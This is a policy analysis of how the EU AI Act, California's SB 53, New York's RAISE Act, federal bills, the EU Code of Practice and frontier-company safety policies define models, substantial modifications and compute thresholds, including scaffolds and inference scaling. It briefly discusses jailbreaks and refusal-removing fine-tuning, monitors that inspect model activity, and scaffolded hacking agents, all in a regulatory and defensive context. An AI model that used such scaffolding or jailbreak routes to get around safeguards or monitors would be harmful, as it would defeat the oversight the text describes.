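Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer to 90% of all questions. Independent models would both be right on $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of questions and would pick the same wrong option on $0.2\times0.2\times\tfrac{1}{3}\approx1.3\%$. So $c_{\text{exp}}\approx0.653$ and $\kappa\approx0.71$, where 1 means perfect agreement. The two versions answer 10% of questions differently, but their capability profiles could be identical if the gains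 and losses cancel at every level of difficulty.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their broad abilities. They set no threshold for either measure and call that a policy choice.

Full testing is a burden, so they also consider proxies that are easier to measure, such as the compute or data used for a change. To test a proxy, researchers would apply one kind of alteration at several strengths to several models and measure the profiles each time. With quantization, for example, they might store the weights in 8, 6 and 4 bits. If the number of bits reliably predicted the distance between profiles, a regulator could set its limit in bits. A single proxy is unlikely to work for every kind of change, because removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one.

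### One scaffold under all three tests

Suppose a host sells access to an open-weight model and adds a scaffold that can search the web and run code. The scaffold raises the success rate on a set of hard programming tasks from 20% to 60% without changing the weights.

Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the model hasn't changed, because the scaffold has no trained parameters. Sun and colleagues class agents with tools as AI systems, so the host has built a system around the model. The host takes on the duties for systems, and the developer keeps the duties for the model. If the scaffold included a verifier that the host had trained, the host would also have developed a second model, though probably not a general-purpose one.

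Under Hacker and Holweg's test, the compute threshold is irrelevant and the result depends on the consequence scan. The closest of their categories is the custom GPT, which they normally treat as an insubstantial modification. Tripling the success rate doesn't count in itself, because their test concerns risk. If the scaffold only makes the model better at repairing accounting software, the host probably has no new duties as a model provider. If it also makes the model much better at breaking into hospital networks, the host could become a model provider. But the factory example suggests they would reserve that result for extreme cases, because they leave most faults in the surrounding system to other law.

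The behavior test could give either answer, because the distance between the model's behavior before and after is zero if testers use the bare weights but may be large if they use the host's service. Pacchiardi and colleagues list scaffolds, tool use, better prompts and choosing among several samples as techniques that don't directly modify the underlying model, which favors testing the weights alone. They leave open how far a regulator should take such layers into account and who would have to run the tests when a third party adds the scaffold.

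### Objections and replies

The result of the parts test is the same whether a scaffold triples the success rate or does nothing, which is a serious weakness if the law's purpose is to control what AI can do. Because the test depends on trained parameters, it could also encourage people who modify models to avoid regulation by changing something else. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company using a high-risk system has a similar incentive, and might adjust prompts instead of fine-tuning so that it can argue the change wasn't substantial, even when the effect is the same.

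Sun and colleagues can reply that they define what a model is and don't claim to settle when a change matters. If a narrow definition leaves a risk uncovered, they want lawmakers to widen the law's scope explicitly instead of stretching the word "model". A court can also hold an app's developers responsible for the layers they added without calling those layers part of the model, as a Shanghai court did in the AlienChat case. The reply handles the terminology well, but it only works if the rules for systems are strong enough. In the EU, the host in the example would mostly have transparency duties, so lawmakers would still have to write a rule to cover the risk.

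Sun and colleagues object that sorting modifications only moves the ambiguity to the word "substantial". This is a little unfair to Hacker and Holweg's published test, because its consequence scan partly defines the word. The scan also covers prompts, so a company couldn't escape it by avoiding fine-tuning. But "major risk" is still a matter of judgment, and the company doing the scan has a reason not to find any. The law uses other vague standards, such as reasonable care, and regulators could narrow this one by publishing decided cases.

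According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), nobody can measure a substantial modification of an agent that changes as it runs without first defining the boundary of its runtime state. If an assistant has stored six months of notes about its users, an assessor has to know whether those notes belong to the system before judging how much it has changed. This supports Sun and colleagues' view that defining the object comes first.

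The behavior test depends on what testers measure. The four-part profile leaves out tendencies, so a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests could have the same profile as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize this and suggest adding a profile of tendencies, but leave it for future work. Their list of what counts as a modification also has a gap. They treat steering as leaving the model unmodified but count training only the bias terms, the $b$ in the formula above, as fine-tuning, even though a steering vector stored in the bias changes the same numbers.

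They reply that the choice of measure is normative and should follow the purpose of the rule. A rule about general-purpose status could measure broad abilities, and a rule about safety could measure refusals or deception. That seems right, but it means a modified model could count as new under one rule but not under another. The Act would then need to separate duties that it currently imposes together.

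### Declaring the boundary in advance

More practically, Ze Shen Chin and Koen Holtman suggested in a 2025 white paper that the provider of a new model should define the model's exact boundaries in its documentation, in advance and on its own initiative. Sun and colleagues, who include Chin, make a similar recommendation. If Moonshot had stated whether its Enforcer was part of Kimi K2, for example, other hosts would have known whether they needed to reproduce it.

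A developer might draw the boundary narrowly to avoid responsibility, or sell a bundle of weights, prompts and filters as one "model", which is how some published model cards already describe such bundles. Sun and colleagues respond that packaging shouldn't affect legal status, so a company whose product contains its own model keeps the duties of a model provider, whatever else is in the product.

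A declared boundary would also help with the other two tests, because both need a fixed original to compare with. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the base model for this reason. If a customized model produces something harmful, testers can try the same request on the base version. If the harm doesn't appear there under standard test conditions, the customization is the likely cause. For the host's scaffold, testers would run the task with the declared configuration alone, then again with the search and code tools attached.

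## Training-compute thresholds and the inference compute they leave out

Hacker and Holweg use a compute threshold only as the first step of their test, but several laws on the most powerful models rely on one much more heavily. A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, and a law applies, or applies more strictly, to models whose training took more operations than that. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the first one at $10^{26}$. The EU's threshold is $10^{25}$, and California and New York use $10^{26}$. The computation customers use to run a finished model doesn't count toward any of these totals.

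### Why legislators count training operations

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the most capable models are the most likely to have dangerous abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, adds several practical reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Training a large model requires a lot of compute. The amount is an objective number that others can verify after training, and developers can estimate it beforehand, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

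Pistillo and colleagues accept that training compute is an imprecise measure of risk and that better algorithms could reduce the compute needed to train an advanced model. They therefore want lawmakers to use the threshold as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, and to keep updating it.

California's law has similar priorities. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Inference compute is hard for developers to predict and for outsiders to verify, since it depends on what many customers do after release.

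### What counts in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in amended form in March 2026, closely resembles SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
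| Training compute | Above $10^{25}$ | Above $10^{26}$ | Above $10^{26}$ |
| Effect of exceeding it | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest | The model is a "frontier model" | The model is a "frontier model" |
| Extra condition for the full duties | None | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Can authorities add a model below the threshold? | Yes | No | No |

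SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. A developer that trains a model with $9\times10^{25}$ operations and then uses $2\times10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning has a frontier model, because the total is $1.1\times10^{26}$. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording.

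A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably has no duties under either law. A "frontier developer" must have trained a frontier model and must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The wording leaves some doubt, because a model's compute total includes the original training run. But if only the company's own compute counts, it would have to use more than $10^{26}$ operations to be covered. The EU's one-third rule sets a lower threshold for modifications of most models.

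Neither state law mentions scaffolds, prompts, tools or decoding. Both define an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A model in a scaffold would fit this definition, which is close to the EU's definition of an AI *system*. But other provisions suggest a narrower meaning. A frontier model has to be trained on a broad data set, and deploying it includes making it available for "combination with other software", which implies that the other software isn't part of the model. Counting the scaffold would hardly affect the compute total, as with the EU's one-third rule.

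Scaffolds matter indirectly, through the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers single incidents in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon. Both laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". A large developer's risk framework should therefore cover combinations in which the model materially contributes, but the laws don't specify which scaffolds to test.

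Before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, a developer must publish a transparency report. Neither law defines "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide what qualifies. One company could count a new tool or a higher reasoning budget while another counts only retraining, and both would comply. Frontier developers with less revenue must also publish transparency reports but don't need a framework, so their criteria can stay private. New York's financial regulator could clarify the phrase, since the state's act lets it make rules.

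An app builder or host that has trained no frontier model has no duties under these laws. If its scaffold helps cause a critical safety incident, the model's developer must report the incident. California's deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers the incident, and New York's is 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened. The app builder doesn't have to tell the developer about the incident. New York's law doesn't prevent a large developer from arguing that someone else was responsible for the harm.

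### The wider definition in SB 1047

California's legislature had earlier passed a bill, SB 1047, that dealt with added software more directly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the bill covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also defined a "covered model derivative," which included copies of such a model combined with other software. The bill addressed the risk of critical harm from a covered model or a derivative, according to a digest by the legislative tracker LegiPlex. The original developer would therefore have had to consider what its model might do inside someone else's scaffold.

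Fine-tuning could produce a new covered model under SB 1047 if it took at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations and cost more than $10 million. The compute figure is 30% of the main threshold, close to the EU's one-third, but it is a fixed number of operations. The bill set no equivalent threshold for adding software, so a model combined with a scaffold remained a derivative of the original however much the scaffold changed its behavior. Some company would therefore always have been responsible, though it might never have heard of the scaffold. SB 53 doesn't use the term "derivative".

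### Federal bills

Federal law could still displace the state rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

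That draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defined an AI model as the "set of parameter values or weights" behind a mathematical function, close to Sun and colleagues' definition. Seven weeks later, its sponsors introduced part of it as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with narrower preemption. The new bill gives "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" the same definition, from a 2020 statute.

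The FRONTIER Act also defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is *deployed* that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the weights, enabling fine-tuning and adding a feature. A developer that connected its model to a web browser might therefore have to publish a new report, even though the weights were the same. The definition is somewhat circular, since a change counts only if it requires an assessment. The bill leaves the detailed criteria to an official in the Commerce Department, who could also raise the $10^{26}$ threshold but not lower it. Only the developer has to report, so an app builder could connect the same model to a browser without reporting anything.

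The bill was referred to two House committees on July 23 and had not advanced by September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Senate negotiators were drafting another bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. They had not published its text when Stan (2026) wrote *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### How extra inference can cross a threshold

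Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that inference compute could undermine all these thresholds. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. If a model runs with $m$ times the usual inference, it performs like one trained with

$$C_{\text{effective}}=C_{\text{training}}\times m^{0.7}$$

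In Ord's example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations gets 10,000 times as much inference compute. The formula gives $10^{24}\times10^{2.8}=10^{26.8}$, which Ord rounds to $10^{27}$. The model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with far more compute than the threshold.

A less extreme case is enough to cross the EU threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with $5\times10^{24}$ operations, half the EU's limit.

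| Inference, relative to normal use | Equivalent training compute | Above $10^{25}$? | Above $10^{26}$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5\times10^{24}$ | No | No |
| 10 | $2.5\times10^{25}$ | Yes | No |
| 27 | $5\times10^{25}$ | Yes | No |
| 100 | $1.3\times10^{26}$ | Yes | Yes |

With 27 times the usual inference compute, the model performs like one trained with ten times as much compute, or five times the EU's limit. The training compute counted under the law is still $5\times10^{24}$ operations in every row of the table, and neither a developer nor an app builder gains new duties by using more inference.

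### What researchers measured

The figure of 0.7 is a rough midpoint of earlier results Ord cites, in which ten times more inference was worth between 3 and 10 times more training. Some of this research used systems very different from today's chatbots, such as the programs that play the board game Hex in Andy Jones's 2021 study. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

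*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives newer figures. The post comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views. MIRI's governance team wants an international ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, so it has a strong interest in whether compute thresholds are reliable. The post compares published results on four tests: GPQA-Diamond, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents.

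To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, leading models trained with about $10^{24}$ operations needed 1.6 million tokens. Models trained with about $10^{25}$ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts themselves give

$$\frac{1{,}600{,}000}{111{,}300}\approx14.4\approx10^{1.2}$$

On either figure, cutting training compute by nine tenths requires between 14 and 25 times as many tokens at inference. The increase in computation may be smaller, because a model trained with less compute is often smaller and uses fewer operations per token.

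This roughly agrees with Ord's rule, but the models compared also differ in age and training method, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. The tests mostly cover science and other questions with checkable answers, whereas the laws are about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The figures therefore make the worked example plausible for exam questions, but they don't establish the same trade-off between training and inference compute for dangerous tasks. Ruiloba Portilla also leaves out repeated sampling.

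### Three gaps and three reforms

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, extends the criticism from thresholds to testing and auditing. It pairs three gaps with three reforms:

- Threshold decoupling: a model trained below the threshold can match a more heavily trained one by reasoning for longer. Developers should declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call.
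- Evaluation staleness: a safety test at one inference budget may not show what the model can do at a higher one. Developers should test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget they will offer.
- Reasoning opacity: auditors can't see hidden reasoning, and visible reasoning may not reflect what actually determined the answer. For high-risk uses, developers should log the full reasoning and show it to auditors on request.

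DeepSeek-R1 is the main example of capability decoupling from training compute. It took about $3.5\times10^{24}$ operations to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. R1 is good evidence that a model can be highly capable with well under $10^{25}$ training operations, but weaker evidence about inference compute, because part of its ability to reason at length came from reinforcement learning, which is training.

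The second reform seems the most useful, since it tests the model in a configuration that customers can buy. The first would miss much of what agents do. Caparelli Piochi describes a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the threshold, with tools to run code and search the web. The bare model passes a test for dangerous capabilities at the standard budget, but the agent can probe a target repeatedly and look up newly published flaws. An app builder could have the agent repeat these steps without exceeding the declared budget on any single call. A declaration would need to cover the whole task, which the model's developer doesn't control when somebody else writes the scaffold.

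The paper acknowledges some of the other limits. Declared budgets work only where a provider controls the servers, so open-weight models would need a disclosure in their documentation instead. The reforms also don't cover small models trained to imitate larger ones, and logs are useful only if the recorded reasoning is faithful.

### Whether the thresholds still work

One reply is that inference is too expensive to replace training at scale. Ord points out that if each task needs 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. This limits how widely a company can offer a heavily amplified model, but not what one person can do with it. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion weights per token, so an agent that made 500 calls of 32,000 tokens each would need about

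$$2\times(5.1\times10^9)\times500\times32{,}000\approx1.6\times10^{17}$$

operations. That is roughly one thirty-millionth of the estimated $4.94\times10^{24}$ used to train the model. Rereading long inputs would add to this, but the task would still be cheap next to training. Caparelli Piochi's remark that inference in agentic deployments can far exceed the training budget is therefore plausible only for very many tasks together. Someone who needs only a few answers about a chemical weapon, a case Ord raises, can afford a large multiplier.

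A better defense of training-compute thresholds is that extra inference stops helping at some point. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off as token use grows, and models with more training score higher at any given token budget. The difference can be larger on hard tasks. gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, and its score on the scientific programming test SciCode rose 5.15 times as fast with additional tokens as the smaller model's did. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more from additional tokens. If the dangerous tasks the threshold is meant to address resemble SciCode, inference is a poor substitute for training there. But each model's rate of improvement comes from only two effort settings, and a better scaffold might raise the score at which it levels off.

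Training a model to reason also uses compute that the laws do count. Ord's later report for the research organization GovAI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), puts the post-training of xAI's Grok 4 at about $10^{26}$ operations, roughly as much as its pre-training. Together, the two would clearly exceed the state threshold. Counting this compute helps the laws cover developers that invest heavily in reasoning, but a capable reasoning model can be trained with far less, as R1 was.

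Another argument is that a threshold is only a first filter, and Ord has moved some way toward this view. The February essay said that inference scaling could "derail" governance by compute thresholds, while the October report says that it could complicate the thresholds but that regulators needn't abandon them. The most capable models will probably still need a lot of training, and they benefit from extra inference too.

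When the filter selects a harmless model, the consequences are small, because the model gets a closer look and perhaps some paperwork. But extra inference can make a model below the threshold dangerous, and the filter misses it. A law then needs another way to cover that model. The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it was trained with fewer than $10^{25}$ operations. SB 53 gives California's authorities no such power, so Ord's criticism is more serious for the state laws than for the EU's.

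Simply adding inference compute to the total wouldn't work well, as Ord recognizes, because the same model would be covered for one customer and not for another, depending on how they used it. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps $10^{24}$ operations for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference, but admits that this would make the rules more complex and less clear.

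### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different approach, entity-based regulation, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A law would select large AI developers, for instance by their research and development spending, and regulate how they manage risk across all their work. In the GovAI report, Ord says this idea gets some support from the possibility that companies will use their best models internally without releasing them.

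US law already combines compute thresholds with financial tests of the company. New York's amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with a $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The FRONTIER Act would reserve its strictest category for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Both still require the company to have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. The bill's spending measure includes training, modification and evaluation but not the cost of running models for customers, so it also omits most inference.

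If a law dropped the compute condition, a covered company would have to manage the risks of its own scaffolds, filters and reasoning budgets whether or not they made a "new" model. It also couldn't avoid the rules by keeping one training run just below a threshold.

Layers added by others would still be hard to regulate. A small company that puts an open-weight model into a dangerous scaffold would spend far too little to meet the test, which is partly meant to exempt small companies. Lawmakers could make the original developer responsible for such uses, as SB 1047 would have done for derivatives. But a developer can monitor requests, limit budgets and cut off customers only when it hosts the model itself, not when others run weights it has published.

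## Safety testing under the EU Code of Practice and company safety policies

A developer can't control every scaffold that other companies write, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI still makes it test how its model behaves in them. The Code does this even though its safety rules concern models, not systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have their own safety policies, which differ in how much of the surrounding software the company tests and when it has to test again.

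### A chapter about models that covers other software

The AI Act gives few details about how developers should evaluate models with systemic risk and reduce those risks. The Code's Safety and Security chapter provides these details. In July 2025 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that they meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

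Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). In a statement printed with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the lead drafters say they had only 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warn that the Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ training operations may cover hundreds of models within a few years, many no longer among the most advanced.

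Recital (b) in the chapter's introduction limits the chapter to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But in the same recital, signatories recognize that their work on risk should also include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, other software that may contain the model, and the computing resources available at inference. These matter because they influence the model's effects, for instance by making safeguards more or less effective.

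Under the recital, the developer therefore has to consider an app builder's scaffold, even though the app builder has no duties under the chapter.

The chapter's glossary supports the same conclusion. One model can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". Sun and colleagues would call a model with a web browser a system, whereas under the Code it is another version of the same model. Unless the context requires otherwise, "model" means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the widely used and those with few or no safeguards. The drafters use "affordances" for what a model's surroundings allow it to do, and list access to tools and computing power as examples.

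### Triggers, elicitation and safeguards

Each signatory writes a framework that describes its methods, then sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report for each model. In the report, the signatory must justify its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Most of the duties that follow depend on whether this justification still holds.

Measure 1.2 sets two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, the developer runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in its framework. The suggested triggers include elapsed time, training compute, inference compute and affordances. A developer could decide, for example, to run a short hacking test every three months and whenever it doubles the maximum reasoning budget. Because the triggers are only suggestions, another developer could leave out inference compute if it can justify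 doing so. A full assessment is compulsory before the model goes on the market, and again when the conditions in Measure 7.6 arise.

Appendix 3.2 concerns elicitation, meaning the effort to find out the most a model can do. Testers have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, such as adjusting the scaffold, the tools and the inference compute, fine-tuning the model and improving the prompts. There are two minimum requirements:

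- Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are assessing. If the scenario is a skilled criminal group attacking a hospital, a few questions in a chat window won't do.
- Testers must match the expected use of the model, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools. This covers products that the developer knows are planned for the model. It also covers products that already use similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own.

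Good elicitation takes time and money. Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations and requires enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. A developer that gave the model only one attempt at each task because fifty were too expensive would have trouble meeting this standard if attackers could afford fifty.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that hold up well enough under attack, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and fine-tuning that removes those refusals. Examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, restricting access to vetted users, and offering tools that help other companies reduce the risk. Filters and access rules don't change the weights, so a developer can meet a duty concerning its model partly by adding safeguards around it.

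The developer also has to consider how it releases the model, since its own filters don't cover downloaded copies.

### When the developer must reassess

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Examples include new tools, more inference compute, changes in how AI systems use the model, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. An update requires a new full assessment, although the developer can keep the parts that are still appropriate.

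The deadline depends on where the change comes from. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the assessment and the update before releasing the change. For other grounds, it should finish "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them. A coding company that connects its own model to a new set of tools therefore tests it before release, but tests an outsider's change only after learning of it.

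If a model is among a developer's most capable on the market, the developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The developer can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment. Developers now release models so quickly that many models will lose their place among the most capable before six months are up. The duty to respond to material changes still applies to those models.

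The company must give the AI Office an update within five business days of approving it. The office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

### What is reasonably foreseeable when customers write the scaffolds

The glossary doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable". Appendix 3.2 calls for *equivalent* scaffolds, which suggests that a developer has to foresee kinds of scaffold rather than individual ones. For example, a developer that sells access to its model to ten thousand app builders needs to know that many of them build coding agents, and to test the model in one of comparable quality, but it doesn't need their code.

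A private scaffold built from ordinary parts, such as search, code execution and retries, is then foreseeable even if the developer never sees it. A new technique that makes models do something nobody has seen them do is probably not foreseeable until somebody publishes it. After that, it is foreseeable even to developers whose models haven't been used with it, because they now know of a product that uses a similar model.

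Part of the duty covers only products that developers know about, which gives them some incentive not to look. Measure 3.5 counters this incentive by requiring "appropriate" monitoring after release. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback and watching software repositories and public forums. A developer that ignored a popular public scaffold would struggle to show that its monitoring was appropriate. It has a better excuse for missing a scaffold that a customer kept secret, though a developer that hosts its own model may see signs of the scaffold in the traffic.

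The Model Report can make the standard more concrete, because Measure 7.2 requires the developer to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. For example, one condition might be that a scaffold raises the model's success rate on a certain hacking test above 35%. If that happened, the developer would find it hard to argue that nothing material had changed, even if it had not foreseen that particular scaffold.

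### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Companies wrote their own safety policies before the Code existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them and traces the idea to a proposal METR made in 2023. These policies typically name dangerous capabilities, describe how the company will test for them and set out what it will do if it finds them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies mainly to deployments rather than models. It covers "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability for which OpenAI hasn't already documented adequate safeguards. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. A significant new feature can also bring an existing model back under review if it makes earlier reports "no longer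 reasonably applicable". Quantized and distilled models ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original stayed below the "High" level, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

OpenAI aims to test for dangerous capabilities with its most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". It also tests with fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. It treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving. It monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its tests "as needed", so a better scaffold can lead to a new assessment, but the policy sets no date for one.

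Tools also appear in definitions of dangerous capabilities. One description of the "Critical" cybersecurity level refers to a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level, because it could do this "with the right tools and access". Weights alone can't break into a system, so this classification is a judgment about what the model can do in a suitable configuration.

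Some of OpenAI's safeguards also depend on the configuration. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that inspect a model's internal activity and its actions. The company requires them whenever Astra runs with tools. For earlier models at the level of its Sol model or above, it requires them only in reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. The monitors add roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work they check. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

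The Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of the company's approach, as OpenAI (2026) explained in May when it published a second document for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU Code. In a few places it is narrower than the Code:

| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|---|
| Changed use that can require an update | Integration into AI systems | Integration into "OpenAI's systems" |
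| Changes to the model given as examples | Further training, more tools, more inference compute | Further training |
| Six-month rule | Provide an updated report, with exceptions | Determine whether to update the report |
| Exception when little has changed | No change in capabilities, tendencies or affordances | No material change in capabilities |

These differences matter most for scaffolds written by outsiders, which change how AI systems use the model but aren't integrations into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's examples are only illustrative, and the document is a public summary of the framework the company maintains under the Code. OpenAI may therefore do more than the summary commits it to, but a customer who reads only the summary can't tell whether it does.

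### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, relies more on a schedule. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering "all publicly deployed models" and some that only Anthropic uses internally. For each model, the report must present the evidence about capabilities and behavior, including test results, and describe the safeguards in place and the remaining risk.

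Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between these reports if it publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also produce one if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of automated research or serious misbehavior than the models already analyzed, and in that case it has 30 days to publish.

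Both events concern models. The rules on Risk Reports don't specify which scaffolds or tools testers must use. A new tool, a larger inference budget or a better scaffold doesn't by itself require an extra report. A scaffold could matter indirectly if Anthropic used it internally and then concluded that the model's risks had grown.

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, dealt with elicitation more explicitly. It required a comprehensive new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The newer policy replaces this with regular reports on all deployed models. The company is therefore less likely to overlook an old model, but the reports could rely on old test results.

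Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do after a bad result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations on its own. Separate documents cover legal requirements that go beyond the policy, so the change doesn't affect Anthropic's duties under the Code.

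### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, addresses severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". It centers on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional safeguards. This framework also applies to the model, but its coverage continues after release. Google DeepMind promises protocols to detect when a model reaches such a level "throughout the model lifecycle".

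In version 2.0, from February 2025, the company said testers would try to give the model suitable scaffolding so that the results also reflected the systems people were likely to build with it. The company could also test more often, or lower the score that raised an alarm, if fast progress was reducing its safety buffer. The timing of tests therefore depends on how quickly capabilities improve, and a new tool or scaffold does not by itself trigger a test.

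The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers version 3.1 an improvement but calls its new governance section thin. It also criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. So when a new scaffold appears after a model's release, Google DeepMind largely decides for itself whether it calls for another test.

### A scaffold that doubles the score

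Suppose a developer that has signed the Code releases a model on March 2, 2026, and runs it on its own servers. In a hacking test, the model breaks into 20% of the target systems. The developer has decided that 50% would put the model in a higher risk tier and require stronger safeguards. On September 2, a small company publishes a scaffold that raises the success rate to 40%.

Under the Code, the developer would go through these steps:

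1. Its monitoring should pick up the scaffold, and a short test can confirm the new score. The "reasonable" time for an update runs from when the developer becomes aware of the problem.
2. The developer decides whether the new score materially undermines its justification. The model is still below 50%, but the margin has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10. Since the Model Report had to include details of the margin, an update seems necessary.
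3. The developer carries out a full assessment. If testing starts on September 7 and takes the suggested 20 business days, it ends on October 2.
4. The developer updates the Model Report and gives it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.
5. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must reduce it before proceeding, for example by improving its filters. It may have to restrict access or withdraw the model.

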